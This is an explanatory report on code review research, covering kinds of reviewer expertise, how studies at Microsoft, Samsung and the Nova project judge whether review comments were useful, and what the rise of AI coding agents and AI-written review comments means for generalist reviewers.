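# Reviewer expertise and what makes code review comments useful

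## Code review, review comments and the kinds of reviewer expertise

In code review, developers check one another's changes to a program before those changes enter the shared codebase. Reviewers read the code, looking for defects and for places where it could be clearer or simpler, and then decide whether to accept the change. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes this as a manual check done without running the software. An older form, the Fagan inspection, required developers to meet, and its cost kept most teams from adopting it. Researchers call the lighter version that replaced it modern code review. Reviewers open the change in a tool when they have time and write their review comments next to the code.

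Code review takes a lot of time. Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, cite a survey in which developers spent about six hours a week preparing code for review or reading other people's code. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that review at Google takes thousands of developer-years every year. Part of that effort is wasted. Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, report that code authors in earlier studies found between 20% and 44% of reviews not useful.

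### One change from submission to approval

Suppose a public library's loan system, written in Python, emails borrowers one day before a book is due. A developer, Ana, wants to give them three days' notice. She edits the file that sends the reminders and the file that holds the settings, writes a few lines about what she did and why, and submits the result. Her edits together form a *change*, and Ana is its *author*. A change is called a "pull request" at GitHub, a "changelist" at Google and a "diff" at Facebook, now Meta, according to *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022).

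Next the change needs a *reviewer*. Ana can invite one, or a colleague with the right access can step in. An invitation does not guarantee a reader. On Gerrit, a review tool common in open-source projects, people can leave an invitation unanswered, as *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) points out. Ben accepts, looks at the old and new code side by side, and writes three comments:

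- On the line that compares today's date with the due date: the server has a single clock, but each branch stores due dates in its own local time, so some reminders will go out on the wrong day.
- On a variable that Ana named `d`: `days_before_due` would be easier to read.
- On the settings file: why does this need to change at all?

Each of these is a *review comment*, a remark tied to particular lines. Google's tool ties it to an exact range of lines and columns in one snapshot of the file. A comment can start a *thread*, where Ana and anyone else on the review can reply. In the Microsoft tool that Bosu and colleagues describe, a thread starts as "Active" and any participant can switch it to "Resolved", "Won't Fix" or another label. Microsoft never defined what the labels mean, and teams use them as they please, which makes it hard for researchers to tell from the labels whether a comment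 helped.

Ana converts the dates and renames the variable. She leaves the code in the third comment unchanged and replies in its thread that each branch should be able to choose its own notice period. Then she uploads a second version. The tool keeps both versions, so Ben can view only the changes she made since he commented. Two, three or four versions were not unusual at Microsoft. Much of the research on review also uses this *version history*, because researchers can match a comment made years ago with the edit that followed it.

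Ben approves Ana's change. On Gerrit he would give a score between −2 and +2, where +1 means that he agrees but wants someone else to confirm, and −1 means that he would like a revision first. Some projects require approval from a maintainer, the developer responsible for that part of the system, and let other people comment but not vote. Once the change has been approved and has passed the automatic checks, it is merged into the main codebase.

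### Five things that go by the name of expertise

Ben's first comment prevented a fault that borrowers would have noticed. He needed expertise to write it, but that word covers at least five things, and one reviewer doesn't always have all of them.

Ben may have already known the file. If he worked on the reminder code last year, he may have run into the clock problem himself. *File familiarity* means a reviewer's record of having edited or reviewed a given file before, and it is the easiest of the five to count. Turzo and Bosu, who studied a large open-source project called Nova, measured editing in four ways: the number of earlier commits (saved sets of edits) the reviewer had made to the file, the reviewer's share of all its commits, the share of its lines the reviewer wrote, and a score that favours recent work. They calculated this score by numbering the file's commits from 1 for the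 oldest to *n* for the newest, then dividing the sum of the reviewer's numbers by the sum of all the numbers, *n*(*n* + 1)/2. In a file with four commits, someone who made only the newest scores 4/10 and someone who made only the oldest scores 1/10. The four measures were so closely correlated that Turzo and Bosu kept only the share of lines. They counted earlier reviews of the file separately. All of these measures record only contact with the file, so in a commit count, for example, fixing a typo counts as much as rewriting the date logic.

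He could also have made the same comment without ever opening the file, if he had worked on the rest of the system long enough to know that branches keep local time. That knowledge comes from *project experience*, a reviewer's record of work across the whole codebase, which Turzo and Bosu measured by the number of files a reviewer had submitted anywhere in the project. Another common measure is tenure, which is easy to compute but rather crude. Turzo and Bosu measured it from a person's first interaction with the project and found many casual contributors with long tenures and very few commits. Bosu and colleagues counted time at Microsoft, so a developer who had spent nine years on one product and a week on another would count as a veteran on both.

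Knowledge of the programming language is a separate kind of expertise. Python raises an error when code tries to order two date-times and only one has a time zone. A fluent Python programmer might have questioned Ana's comparison for that reason, without knowing anything about libraries or their branches. The obvious way to measure language knowledge is to count a reviewer's earlier work in files of that language. But a study can only detect its effect if the data mix languages, and many don't. More than 90% of the Nova sample came from Python files, so Turzo and Bosu left file type out of their analysis. Google keeps a formal record through its readability certification, an internal approval that an engineer writes and reviews code in a given language to the company's standard.

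Specialist knowledge is another kind of expertise. If the reminder email had a link that renews the loan without a login, a security specialist would want to know who else could get that link, whatever the file, project or language. Version histories don't record this kind of knowledge. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (Rahman, Roy and Kula, 2018) offers a partial substitute. It computes the percentage of the external libraries (ready-made code from outside the project) used in a file under review that the reviewer was familiar with. This measures familiarity with tools, but a developer can use an encryption library for years and still have little idea how an attacker would get around it.

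The fifth kind is skill at reviewing itself: reading the whole change, including the dull settings file, noticing that no test covers the new notice period, and writing the remark so that the author can act on it. Rahman and colleagues print two real comments from a company's reviews that show the difference in wording. One reads, in full, "Only check postable services?" and led to no edit. The other pointed out that a default value made one of two ways of calling a function unnecessary, and the author changed the code. (Its writer also had to know about the default, so skill is not the whole story even here.)

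Reviewing skill is usually measured by the number of reviews a person has done, but this can be hard to separate from coding experience. In the Nova data, the number of reviews people had done was so strongly correlated with how much code they had written that Turzo and Bosu dropped the review count and kept the coding count. Any benefit that such a model assigns to coding experience could therefore come partly from practice at reviewing. One could instead score reviewers by how often their past comments helped, but that is circular if the aim is to explain why some comments help.

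### The generalist reviewer

These distinctions matter more when the person approving a change lacks some of the five kinds of expertise. In a small team, that person often has all five, but coding agents, AI programs that write code from instructions in ordinary language, make this less likely. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 started with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. These are percentages of changes, not lines of code, and include only the agents that GitHub could detect. About 87% of the agent-started changes touched more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest.

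Someone still has to approve the code changes that AI agents make. An agent can edit a dozen files in the time it takes a colleague to read one, and the developer who instructed it may never have opened most of them. There are signs that reviewing has become the slow step. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. With agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. The firms wrote code faster, but not all of that gain reached their finished software.

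In this report, a *generalist reviewer* is a competent developer who has little or no familiarity with the files being changed. The question is how useful this person's comments are, and whether project experience, language knowledge, a specialism or reviewing skill can make up for not knowing the files. If only people who know a file can comment usefully on it, a generalist's approval of an agent-written change is close to a formality, and the few people who know the files limit how much agents can safely contribute. If useful comments depend mostly on the other kinds of expertise, a company can spread its reviews much more widely.

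*Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) cites a survey at Mozilla in which developers agreed almost unanimously that a reviewer's experience affects the quality of a review. It is much less clear which kind of experience matters. The same paper cites one study that linked a reviewer's earlier work on a file to more useful comments, and another that found no significant link.

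### Five kinds of evidence and four statistical terms

Some of that disagreement may come from how researchers measure review quality. They cannot observe it directly, so they rely on indirect signs, and Ben's three comments would be rated differently depending on which sign they chose.

The simplest way to find out whether a comment was useful is to ask Ana. She would surely call the time-zone comment useful. She might not care about the new variable name, and she would probably dismiss the question, since she had to answer it and it improved nothing. Her rating measures *the author's opinion*, so it depends on her judgement. If she and Ben had both misunderstood how branches store dates, she would have thanked him for a wrong correction.

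Asking authors is slow, so many studies look for a later edit instead. They count a comment as a *change trigger* if a later version of the change has an edit at or near the commented lines. By that rule, two of Ben's three comments are change triggers, and the one that led to a renamed variable counts as much as the one that led to corrected dates.

Other researchers judge a review by whether *a later bug* turns up in the code it covered. If borrowers at one branch complain in the spring, and a developer traces the fault to lines that Ben approved, then his review let a defect through. This measure comes closest to what users care about, but it is only weakly related to the usefulness of any single comment, because a file can stay free of bugs after a careless review if the change was easy.

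In an experiment, the researcher plants the time-zone fault in the code, gives the same code to a group of developers and counts how many report it. She measures *a planted defect found*, under conditions that she controls and that may not resemble a normal working day.

The last kind of evidence concerns *reviewer recommenders*, which are programs that suggest reviewers. Their makers usually test them on old changes, which is called a backtest. They hide the fact that Ben reviewed Ana's change, run the program to get a list of suggested reviewers, and give it a point if Ben is on the list. A point means *a past assignment matched*, even if a colleague would have done a better job than Ben.

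Such methods are often scored by precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the items a method selects that belong to the target category, and *recall* is the share of the items in that category that the method selects. Bosu and colleagues tested a program for recognising useful comments on 125 comments, 97 of which developers had rated as useful. The program flagged 105 comments, including 91 of the 97, so its precision was 91/105, or 87%, and its recall was 91/97, or 94%. Both measures are needed because a program that flagged all 125 comments would have perfect recall and 78% precision without distinguishing useful comments from the rest.

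The other two terms belong to regression, a method that relates an outcome to several factors at once. A *regression coefficient* is the amount by which the predicted outcome differs when one factor is a unit higher and the others stay the same. Turzo and Bosu scored comments for usefulness on a scale that runs up to five and found a coefficient of −0.048 for how long the review took, measured so that one unit is a tenfold increase. Other factors being equal, comments in reviews that took ten times as long scored about 0.05 points lower. This difference is statistically significant but tiny. It doesn't prove that delay makes comments worse, since an overloaded reviewer could be both late and careless.

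An *odds ratio* compares two groups by their odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For instance, Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, reports that the odds of needing later fixes were 1.62 times as high for merged agent-written changes as for human ones in the same projects. This means roughly "62% more likely" only if fixes are rare. If half of the human changes had needed a fix, an odds ratio of 1.62 would put the agents' share at 62%, not the 81% that "62% more likely" would imply.

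## How researchers decide whether a review comment was useful

Much of the research on useful review comments goes back to interviews with seven Microsoft developers. Bosu and colleagues chose developers with different amounts of experience from four projects and showed each one 20 to 25 randomly selected review comments on their own recent changes. The developers rated each comment as useful, somewhat useful or not useful, briefly explained why, and chose a category for it from a printed list. Bosu and colleagues interviewed the developers who had made the changes because they considered a change's author the best judge of whether a comment had helped. The half-hour interviews produced 145 ratings.

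The developers called almost 69% of the comments useful or somewhat useful. The top rating usually went to comments that identified a functional defect, meaning code that does the wrong thing when it runs, though most comments were about other matters. Developers also liked warnings about rare situations where their code would fail. Newcomers to a team valued advice on its conventions and on which existing tools to use.

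More than 60% of the comments rated "somewhat useful" concerned documentation, layout, the organisation of the code or a different way of solving the problem. Such things rarely change what a program does today, but they affect how hard it will be to maintain. Some developers rated nit-picking comments, such as those on indentation, names and typos, as useful, while others rated them only somewhat useful.

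Most of the comments that the developers rated not useful were false alarms or fit none of the listed categories. Many in the second group were questions or praise. The developers accepted that a reviewer may learn something by asking how a function works, and praise can encourage good coding and good relations, but neither changes the code. They also gave low ratings to comments about future work or about old code in the same file. They were judging whether a comment had improved the change under review.

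### Turning the ratings into a classifier

Bosu and colleagues needed a program to rate the millions of comments they wanted to study. 145 examples were too few to train one, so the three researchers labelled 844 more themselves, from Azure, Bing, Exchange, Office and Visual Studio. They read each thread and the code it referred to. If the code's author hadn't replied, they checked whether a later version contained the suggested edit.

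The researchers also dropped the middle rating, "somewhat useful". They counted all of these comments as useful, including nit-picks, because interviewees had said such comments still improved their code. To check their consistency, all three researchers labelled the same 100 comments, and they disagreed on only three. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.947, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers clearly applied their guide in the same way, but the recipients of the 844 comments might not have agreed with them.

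The most important signal, which came from the interviews, was that useful comments were very often followed by an edit close to the commented lines. A comment followed by such an edit is called a change trigger. The program follows the commented line through later versions, even if other edits have moved it up or down, and looks for a change nearby. Bosu and colleagues tried distances from zero to ten lines. A wider window catches fixes made slightly further away but also picks up more unrelated edits. A window of one line worked best. On its own, this test had a precision of 88% and a recall of 78%, so more than a fifth of the useful comments had no edit that close.

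Comments were also more often useful when the code's author had not replied in the thread (88%) than when they had (49%), probably because an author who agrees often just fixes the code. About 80% of the comments with the status "Resolved" or "Closed" were useful, while 92% of those marked "Won't Fix" were not. The words "please", "should" and "remove" were more common in useful comments, and "why" and "how" were more common in the others. Sentiment analysis software classed 51% of the comments as extremely negative, and 57% of these were useful, compared with about 79% of the neutral or mildly negative ones.

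The researchers combined the signals in a decision tree, a series of questions that a program learns from labelled examples. The tree first checks for an edit within one line of the comment. Thread status is the next most important signal, and the tree also uses the number of comments in the thread, the version of the change that the comment was made on, and the sentiment. In repeated tests on comments held back from training, the tree had a precision of 89% and a recall of 85%, and it misclassified about 17% of comments.

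Five developers, two of whom had taken part in the interviews, then rated 125 comments. Measured against their ratings, the tree identified useful comments with 87% precision and 94% recall. It was less accurate on the 28 comments they rated as not useful, labelling 14 of them as useful.

Such errors would distort a study of reviewers only if they were more common for some kinds of reviewer or change than for others. Bosu and colleagues had no reason to think they were, but acknowledged that they had no evidence either way. They then used the tree to classify about 1.5 million comments.

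### Three comments put through the rule

There is some reason to expect uneven errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose Ana, the developer of the library's loan system, now adds a link to the reminder email that lets borrowers renew a book. Ben reviews the change and writes three comments:

- On a variable called `cnt`: `renewals_used` would be clearer. Ana renames it.
- On the line that saves the number of renewals on the branch's own server: what happens if someone borrows at one branch and renews at another? Ana realises that borrowers could renew for ever by switching branches. She replies that the count belongs in the central database and that she will move it in a separate change before the link goes live. She leaves the line alone for now.
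- On the line that runs when a borrower clicks the link: this renews the book even if somebody else has reserved it. Ben is right. Ana adds the missing check in another file, where it will also cover renewals at the desk.

| Ben's comment | Edit within one line? | Result under the rule | Ana's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `cnt` | Yes | Useful | Useful, but minor |
| Renewals at another branch | No | Not useful | Very useful |
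| Reserved books | No | Not useful | Very useful |

The rule gets the two most important of the three comments wrong. The full decision tree might correctly classify the warning about reserved books as useful, since Ana would probably mark its thread as "Resolved". It is less likely to do so for the question about branches, because that thread contains a discussion, which counted against comments at Microsoft. Ana may also have marked it "Won't Fix", a label that Microsoft authors occasionally used to postpone a change they agreed with. The rule can also classify a useless comment as useful. If Ben had written "nice and clear" on the line below `cnt`, the rule would have counted his praise as useful because Ana renamed `cnt`.

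A later edit is a good test of usefulness for comments on local details, where the problem and the fix are on the same line. It works less well for comments on how parts of a system fit together. If the reviewers who know a system best write more of those, the test will understate how useful their comments are.

### The rule in other hands

Ahmed and Eisty (2023), in *Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments*, found several definitions of a useful comment in the seven studies they reviewed, which were published between 2014 and 2023. The earliest study compared the words of a comment with the author's description of the change. Another, by Meyers and colleagues, used the "Done" button in the review tool of Google's Chromium project, which authors click after dealing with a comment. A click shows that the author dealt with the comment, wherever the fix was made, but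 a missing click is weak evidence that the comment was ignored. Meyers and colleagues inspected 2,047 comments that their program had classed as not acted upon, and could confirm this for only 800.

At Microsoft, researchers treated an edit near a comment as one sign that the comment was useful, and they checked that sign against people's ratings. Rahman and colleagues used nearby edits as the definition of usefulness. They classified 1,116 comments from a software company, labelling a comment useful if an edit followed within one to ten lines of it, a wider window than the one that had worked best at Microsoft. They labelled about 56% of the comments useful.

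The program RevHelper is meant to help reviewers improve a weak comment before sending it, so it has to predict usefulness before there are any replies or later edits to look at. It uses the comment's wording and the reviewer's record, and the record turned out to predict usefulness better. One measure of wording is the vocabulary that the comment shares with the changed code. RevHelper feeds these signals to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, in this case 2,000.

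RevHelper classified 66% of comments correctly. A program that called every comment useful would have scored about 55% on the same data. Rahman and colleagues then tested RevHelper on 366 new comments, where it scored 65%. But 72% of those comments were useful, so calling every comment useful would have been more accurate. RevHelper did identify 29% of the comments that led to no nearby edit, while the simpler program would have identified none. However, nearly two thirds of RevHelper's warnings that a comment was not useful were wrong, and reviewers would probably learn to ignore them.

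The Microsoft tree has also been hard to apply at other companies. Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explanations*, adapted it to Gerrit to select useful comments from eight open-source Google projects. They had to match Microsoft's thread labels to Gerrit's and replace the sentiment software, which was not public. The filter found no useful comments in three of the eight projects. Differences in how the projects use their tools seem a likelier explanation than a complete lack of useful comments. The researchers read 793 comments that had passed the filter and found that 84 contained neither a suggestion nor a reason for one. Some just said "ditto", and others were praise.

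Sentiment seems to be an especially unreliable signal of usefulness. Microsoft's original software had rated most Microsoft comments extremely negative, but when Rahman and colleagues ran the same software on the comments they studied, it rated none of them negative.

### Samsung's reviewer scores

Samsung's research centre in Bangladesh wanted a classifier to help choose its best reviewers, who received an award every two months. A quality team had been choosing them by reading all the comments from that period and judging which were useful. In 2021, Hasan, Iqbal and colleagues described in *Using a Balanced Scorecard to Identify Opportunities to Improve Code Review Effectiveness* how they automated this work.

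Researchers repeated the Microsoft interviews with 14 developers and then built a web application in which authors could rate the comments on their own code changes. The authors rated 2,004 comments and marked 81% of them "useful". Interviewees disagreed about some kinds of comment here too. Four considered praise not useful and one considered it useful, while three considered suggestions about documentation useful and two did not.

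The Samsung classifier is also a random forest, but it runs after the review has finished, so it can use replies and later edits as well as wording and experience. Its labels matched the authors' on 87% of comments, and it correctly labelled 60% of those the authors had rated not useful. An expert from the quality team labelled a tenth of the comments and agreed with the authors on only 62% of them. In their routine assessments, the team had mostly read the threads and rarely looked at the code, which may explain part of the gap. This is a reason to be cautious about usefulness labels from outsiders, although the Microsoft researchers did check the code.

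Hasan and colleagues also rebuilt the Microsoft tree and RevHelper for the Samsung comments, leaving out one signal from each that they couldn't obtain. These versions were 75% and 79% accurate, both below the 81% from labeling every comment "useful". The comparison is a little unfair, because the classifiers are meant to find useless comments and the constant label never finds any. Still, it shows why accuracy figures in this field need a baseline. Ahmed and Eisty report that, across the studies they reviewed, classifiers beat the constant label by only about 6 to 10 percentage points.

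At Samsung, the classifications feed a dashboard that ranks reviewers. One of its scores, called review impact, gives 10 points for each review a developer takes part in and 15 for each useful comment, and deducts 2 for each of the others:

impact = 10 × reviews + 15 × useful comments − 2 × other comments

Hasan and colleagues illustrate their scores with invented developers. Developer A joins 26 reviews and writes 30 comments, 20 of them useful, which makes 260 + 300 − 20 = 540 points. Developer B joins 25 reviews and writes 40 comments, 22 of them useful, for 250 + 330 − 36 = 544. B comes out ahead despite having written almost twice as many useless comments. (Another score on the dashboard, review efficiency, reverses the order. It adds the useful comments per comment written to the useful comments per review, and multiplies the sum by the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of reviews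 plus one.)

Hasan and colleagues kept the penalty small so that it wouldn't discourage reviewers from raising concerns. But a corrected typo earns the same 15 points as a prevented crash, and typos are much easier to find, so a reviewer who wants the award has an incentive to write many small, safe corrections.

Hasan and colleagues report that nine employees rated the dashboard 7.4 out of 10 on average after a two-week trial, and three said it had already helped them make decisions. These are opinions about the tool, and the researchers do not show that comments improved. A confidentiality agreement prevented them from describing what managers did with the results.

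### Grading comments by category

Turzo and Bosu objected to giving the same label to a comment that suggests a new variable name and one that identifies a critical defect, and tried to replace the yes-or-no label with a grade. Two researchers independently sorted 2,500 comments from the Nova project into 18 categories, such as logic errors, documentation, naming and praise, and labelled each comment as useful or not. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68 for the categories and 0.84 for usefulness.

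Their rule for usefulness is broader than the later-edit test. A comment counts as useful if the code's author acknowledges the problem, makes the suggested change, or explicitly postpones it to a future change. Under this rule, all three of Ben's comments are useful.

To find out how useful each category was, Turzo and Bosu surveyed developers in OpenDev, the open-source community that Nova belongs to. About 3,200 people received the survey email, and 160 gave usable answers. Respondents rated 16 of the categories on a scale of one to five, based on a short definition of each. They also rated two real comments from each category on a scale of one to ten, without seeing the category's name. The table gives some of the results, with the ratings of real comments halved to match the five-point scale.

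| Category | Rating from definition | Rating from examples | Share of Nova comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional defect (missing or wrong behaviour) | 4.50 | 4.26 | 0.5% |
| Validation (failure to catch bad input) | 3.81 | 4.50 | 3.7% |
| Logic error | 4.51 | 3.71 | 2.3% |
| Question | 4.08 | 3.89 | 13.6% |
| Documentation | 3.83 | 3.63 | 33.3% |
| Naming | 3.11 | 3.75 | 3.5% |
| Praise | 2.99 | 3.07 | 4.2% |
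| Layout | 3.12 | 2.71 | 3.9% |

Developers rated questions far higher in Turzo and Bosu's OpenDev survey than at Microsoft. The two communities may value questions differently, and several OpenDev developers wrote that a good question can lead to a better design. But the Microsoft developers rated questions they had recently received, whereas Turzo and Bosu chose examples whose subject was clear. Their survey may therefore show how useful developers find good questions, while the Microsoft ratings reflect the usual mix of good and bad ones.

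Turzo and Bosu used the ratings to score all 2,500 comments. A comment that was not useful got 0, and a useful one got the average rating of its category's two examples. This only partly solves the original problem, because every useful comment about a logic error scores 3.71, however serious the error. Every useful comment about naming scores slightly higher, at 3.75. Turzo and Bosu suggest that some developers saw the two logic examples as minor, so a different pair of screenshots could have changed the scores.

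### Comments written by AI reviewers

AI tools now write review comments too, and researchers have started to study whether code authors act on them. For *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 22,000 comments that 16 such tools had posted on GitHub. The one-line test would have been almost useless for these comments because of where the tools place them. ChatGPT-CodeReview, which wrote about 88% of them, reviews all the changes in a file together and usually attaches its comment to the last changed block, whatever the comment is about. Some other tools post one message about the whole pull request, with no line attached.

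Sun and colleagues instead used a language model to determine first whether an author could act on a comment, and then whether the author addressed it. Because this method depends on what the comment means, it could give Ben credit for the check that Ana added in another file. They report high accuracy against human labels, but Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, points to research in which agreement between language models and people varied strongly between software tasks, so a good result on one set of comments may not carry over to another. Farrag also describes a 2026 study in which Haider and Zimmermann used a language model to sort comments on agent-written changes into twelve themes, then checked its labels against one person's.

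The AI tools' success varied widely. Authors were more likely to change their code after a comment that was short, included code and referred to a specific block of changes. Comments also succeeded more often when a developer had requested the review than when the tool ran automatically. Farrag, citing Sun and colleagues, reports that AI-written comments lead to changes less often than human ones.

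This doesn't prove that the AI comments were worse. Authors can ignore a program without offending anyone, and the better results for requested reviews suggest that an author's willingness to listen affects the outcome too. The finding may also be out of date. Sun and colleagues selected the tools in January 2025, and many ran on models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, which are far weaker than current ones.

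### What a usefulness score leaves out

All these methods assess only the comments that reviewers wrote, not the faults they missed. If Ben corrects one typo in Ana's change and overlooks a fault that deletes loan records, his usefulness density, the share of his comments that count as useful, is 100%. The methods also leave out reviews without any comments. At Samsung, more than a third of changes received none. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to reviewers finding the code acceptable, but some of those reviewers may not have looked carefully.

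The scores also leave out what reviewers learn. A new colleague may learn how loans work by asking a question that the Microsoft developers would have rated not useful, and may write better comments next year as a result. A quarter of the OpenDev developers mentioned knowledge sharing when Turzo and Bosu asked what makes a review useful. The researchers left it out of their scores because an outsider can hardly judge it from a single comment.

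Finally, usefulness density doesn't account for how serious a problem is. A reviewer who corrects nine typos and asks one idle question has a density of 90%. Another who discovers that renewals cancel other people's reservations, and also asks one idle question, has a density of 50%. This affects the comparison between generalist reviewers and those who know the files, because almost anyone can spot a typo. Documentation alone made up a third of the Nova comments, so the two groups could have similar densities even if only the reviewers who knew the files caught the serious faults.

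## Comment histories: does knowing the file make comments more useful?

In the last stage of the Microsoft study, Bosu and colleagues ran their classifier on 1,496,340 comments from 190,050 reviews of Azure, Bing, Visual Studio, Exchange and Office code. It classed 65.5% of the comments as useful, and the share varied only from 63.3% for Exchange to 68.6% for Azure. The researchers then checked whether each reviewer had edited or reviewed the same file before.

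### A few earlier reviews go a long way at Microsoft

People who had reviewed the file before had a usefulness density of 65% to 71%, depending on the product, compared with 32% to 37% for those reviewing it for the first time. The density rose with the number of earlier reviews up to about five, then levelled off at 70% to 80%.

Having edited the file before mattered less. At Bing, reviewers who had edited the file at least once scored 11 points higher than those who hadn't. The gap was 8 points at Azure, 5 at Office, 4 at Visual Studio and 1 at Exchange. Further edits didn't raise the score, even for reviewers who had changed a file ten times.

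Bosu and colleagues think reviewing looks more important than editing because developers usually review a file before they edit it. Many teams let new developers review code before they may change it, so anyone making a first edit has probably reviewed the file already. Consistent with this, reviewers who had never edited the file still scored between 60% and 67% for usefulness, which would be impossible if most of their comments had come from first-time reviewers. A generalist reviewer could apparently get most of the benefit of file familiarity from a handful of reviews, without ever editing the file.

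It is less certain that doing reviews taught people to comment well. Teams may keep inviting only the reviewers whose comments helped, in which case the people with five earlier reviews were better from the start. Usefulness density also rose over the years in four of the five products, and reviewers with long records tend to appear later in that period, but the rise was too small to account for a gap of more than 30 points.

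New employees began at about 60%, although most files must have been new to them. This is hard to reconcile with the very low score of first-time reviewers. Perhaps new employees soon settled on a small set of files and reviewed those repeatedly.

### How the classifier treats questions

Bosu and colleagues suggest that first-time reviewers don't know a file's design, so they ask how it works or report problems that aren't there. It seems fair that a false alarm lowers a reviewer's score, because it wastes the author's time. A lower score is less clearly fair for clarifying questions, which the researchers labelled as not useful in the training examples, even one about how someone had tested a component. Such questions also tend to produce discussion and no nearby edit, both of which count against a comment.

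An invented example shows how much this could matter. Ben knows the file that sends a library's reminder emails. He writes ten comments on Ana's changes to it. Seven lead to fixes and three are false alarms, so his usefulness density is 70%. Carla, who has never opened the file, writes the same ten comments and also asks ten questions to find out how the code works. Seven of her 20 comments are useful, so her density is 35%.

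That is about the gap Bosu and colleagues found, yet Carla caught every fault Ben did. Her score is partly fair, since Ana had to deal with twice as many comments to get the same seven fixes, but it also partly follows from the definition of a useful comment. Real first-time reviewers may well miss faults too. Bosu and colleagues don't report how many of their comments were questions, false alarms or real problems, so nobody can tell from the density how much of the gap comes from each.

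### Teams, large changes and build files

About three quarters of the comments came from people on the author's own team, usually four to ten developers with the same manager. Reviewers from other teams scored slightly higher for usefulness in all five products, but Bosu and colleagues concluded that the difference, which ranged from 0.2 points at Office to 3.1 at Visual Studio, was too small to notice in practice. They had expected teammates to write more useful comments, because teammates know the author and have a greater stake in the code.

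The comparison suggests that belonging to the author's team adds little by itself. An outsider picked at random might still do worse than a teammate, since an author may invite someone from another team for a specific reason, such as the change affecting that person's code or the person being a specialist.

Usefulness density also fell as the number of files in a change grew. Developers had told Bosu and colleagues that larger changes take more effort to review properly. The researchers think reviewers respond by skimming, which leads to more false alarms and questions, and they recommend smaller changes. Part of the fall could be an artefact of the classifier, which first checks for an edit within a line of the comment. In a change with 30 files, the right fix is more likely to be somewhere else. Bosu and colleagues themselves gave errors concentrated in large reviews as an example of something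 that would bias their results.

Source code had the highest density of useful comments, at 70%. Build files, which tell tools how to assemble a program, had 65%, though makefiles, one type of build file, had only 53%. Visual Studio solution files, which list the parts of a software project, had 57%. Reviewers may find it hard to tell how an edit to such a file will affect the rest of the system. Bosu and colleagues add that review tools and habits focus on source code.

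### A much smaller gap at another company

Rahman and colleagues checked the Microsoft findings on 1,116 comments from four Python systems at one company, which they had labelled as useful or not based on nearby edits. Reviewers who had edited the file before wrote 46% of the useful comments and 49% of the others. Reviewers who had reviewed it before wrote 87% and 85%, respectively.

These percentages are shares of the useful comments and of the other comments, whereas Microsoft's are shares of each reviewer group's comments. The sample contained 618 useful comments and 498 others, so the percentages can be converted to usefulness densities. Reviewers who had edited the file had a density of 54%, against 57% for those who hadn't. Reviewers who had reviewed it before had a density of 56%, against 51% for first-time reviewers. That difference is between five and six points, compared with more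 than 30 at Microsoft. Only 156 comments came from first-time reviewers, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues nevertheless concluded that experience with a file can significantly influence usefulness, and researchers often cite them in support of the Microsoft result, but their test results are mixed. When they compared how much code the reviewers had written across the whole system, a Kruskal–Wallis test showed a significant difference between useful and other comments, but a Mann–Whitney test did not. These tests are equivalent for two groups, so the researchers must have applied them to different comparisons. Reviewers' experience reviewing the file did differ significantly between useful and other comments, but only by 0.05 standard deviations, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

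They also point out that the quarter of reviewers with the most reviewing experience wrote 160 useful comments, while the least experienced quarter wrote 136. But the most experienced quarter also wrote 126 comments that were not useful, so 56% of its comments were useful, about the average for the whole sample.

The best evidence for experience in this study comes from the prediction program, RevHelper. A version that used only reviewers' records classified 65% of comments correctly, compared with 57% for a version that used only the wording. But Rahman and colleagues split the comments at random into training and test sets, and comments by the same reviewer on the same file have almost the same record, so the program may have learned to recognise particular reviewers and files. On the 366 new comments, the version that used only records was right 62% of the time, so it too did worse than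 calling every comment useful.

### Project experience counts for more in Nova

People who know a file usually know the rest of the project as well, and neither the Microsoft study nor the RevHelper study separated the two. Turzo and Bosu tried to, with a regression on 2,500 comments from Nova. They started with 21 factors, removed six that closely duplicated others, and used the remaining 15 to predict each comment's usefulness score. Useless comments scored 0, and most useful ones scored between 3.6 and 4.

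The table gives the results on reviewer experience, team relations and change size. The 95% interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and a result is significant if that range excludes zero.

| Factor | Increase | Effect on score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the reviewer had submitted to the project | Tenfold | +0.134 | 0.069 to 0.199 |
| Reviewer's earlier reviews of the file | Tenfold | +0.017 | −0.052 to 0.086 |
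| Lines the reviewer wrote, relative to the file's length | One unit | −0.006 | −0.027 to 0.014 |
| Earlier reviews involving the same author and reviewer | Tenfold | −0.040 | −0.076 to −0.004 |
| Reviewer's time in the project | One month | −0.006 | −0.011 to −0.001 |
| Files in the change | One file | −0.001 | −0.008 to 0.006 |

Neither measure of file familiarity had a significant effect. Coding experience in the project was the strongest factor, in that removing it would have worsened the model's fit the most, but its effect was small. All else being equal, a reviewer who had submitted 1,000 files would score only about 0.27 points higher per comment than one who had submitted ten.

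A model with all 15 factors had an R-squared of 0.026, on a scale where 0 means it fits no better than a model without any factors and 1 means a perfect fit. Turzo and Bosu blame the low value partly on the many comments about routine matters such as documentation, which almost anyone can write. They also argue, correctly, that a weak model can still identify real relationships. But a manager who knew all 15 facts about a review could say very little about how useful a given comment would be.

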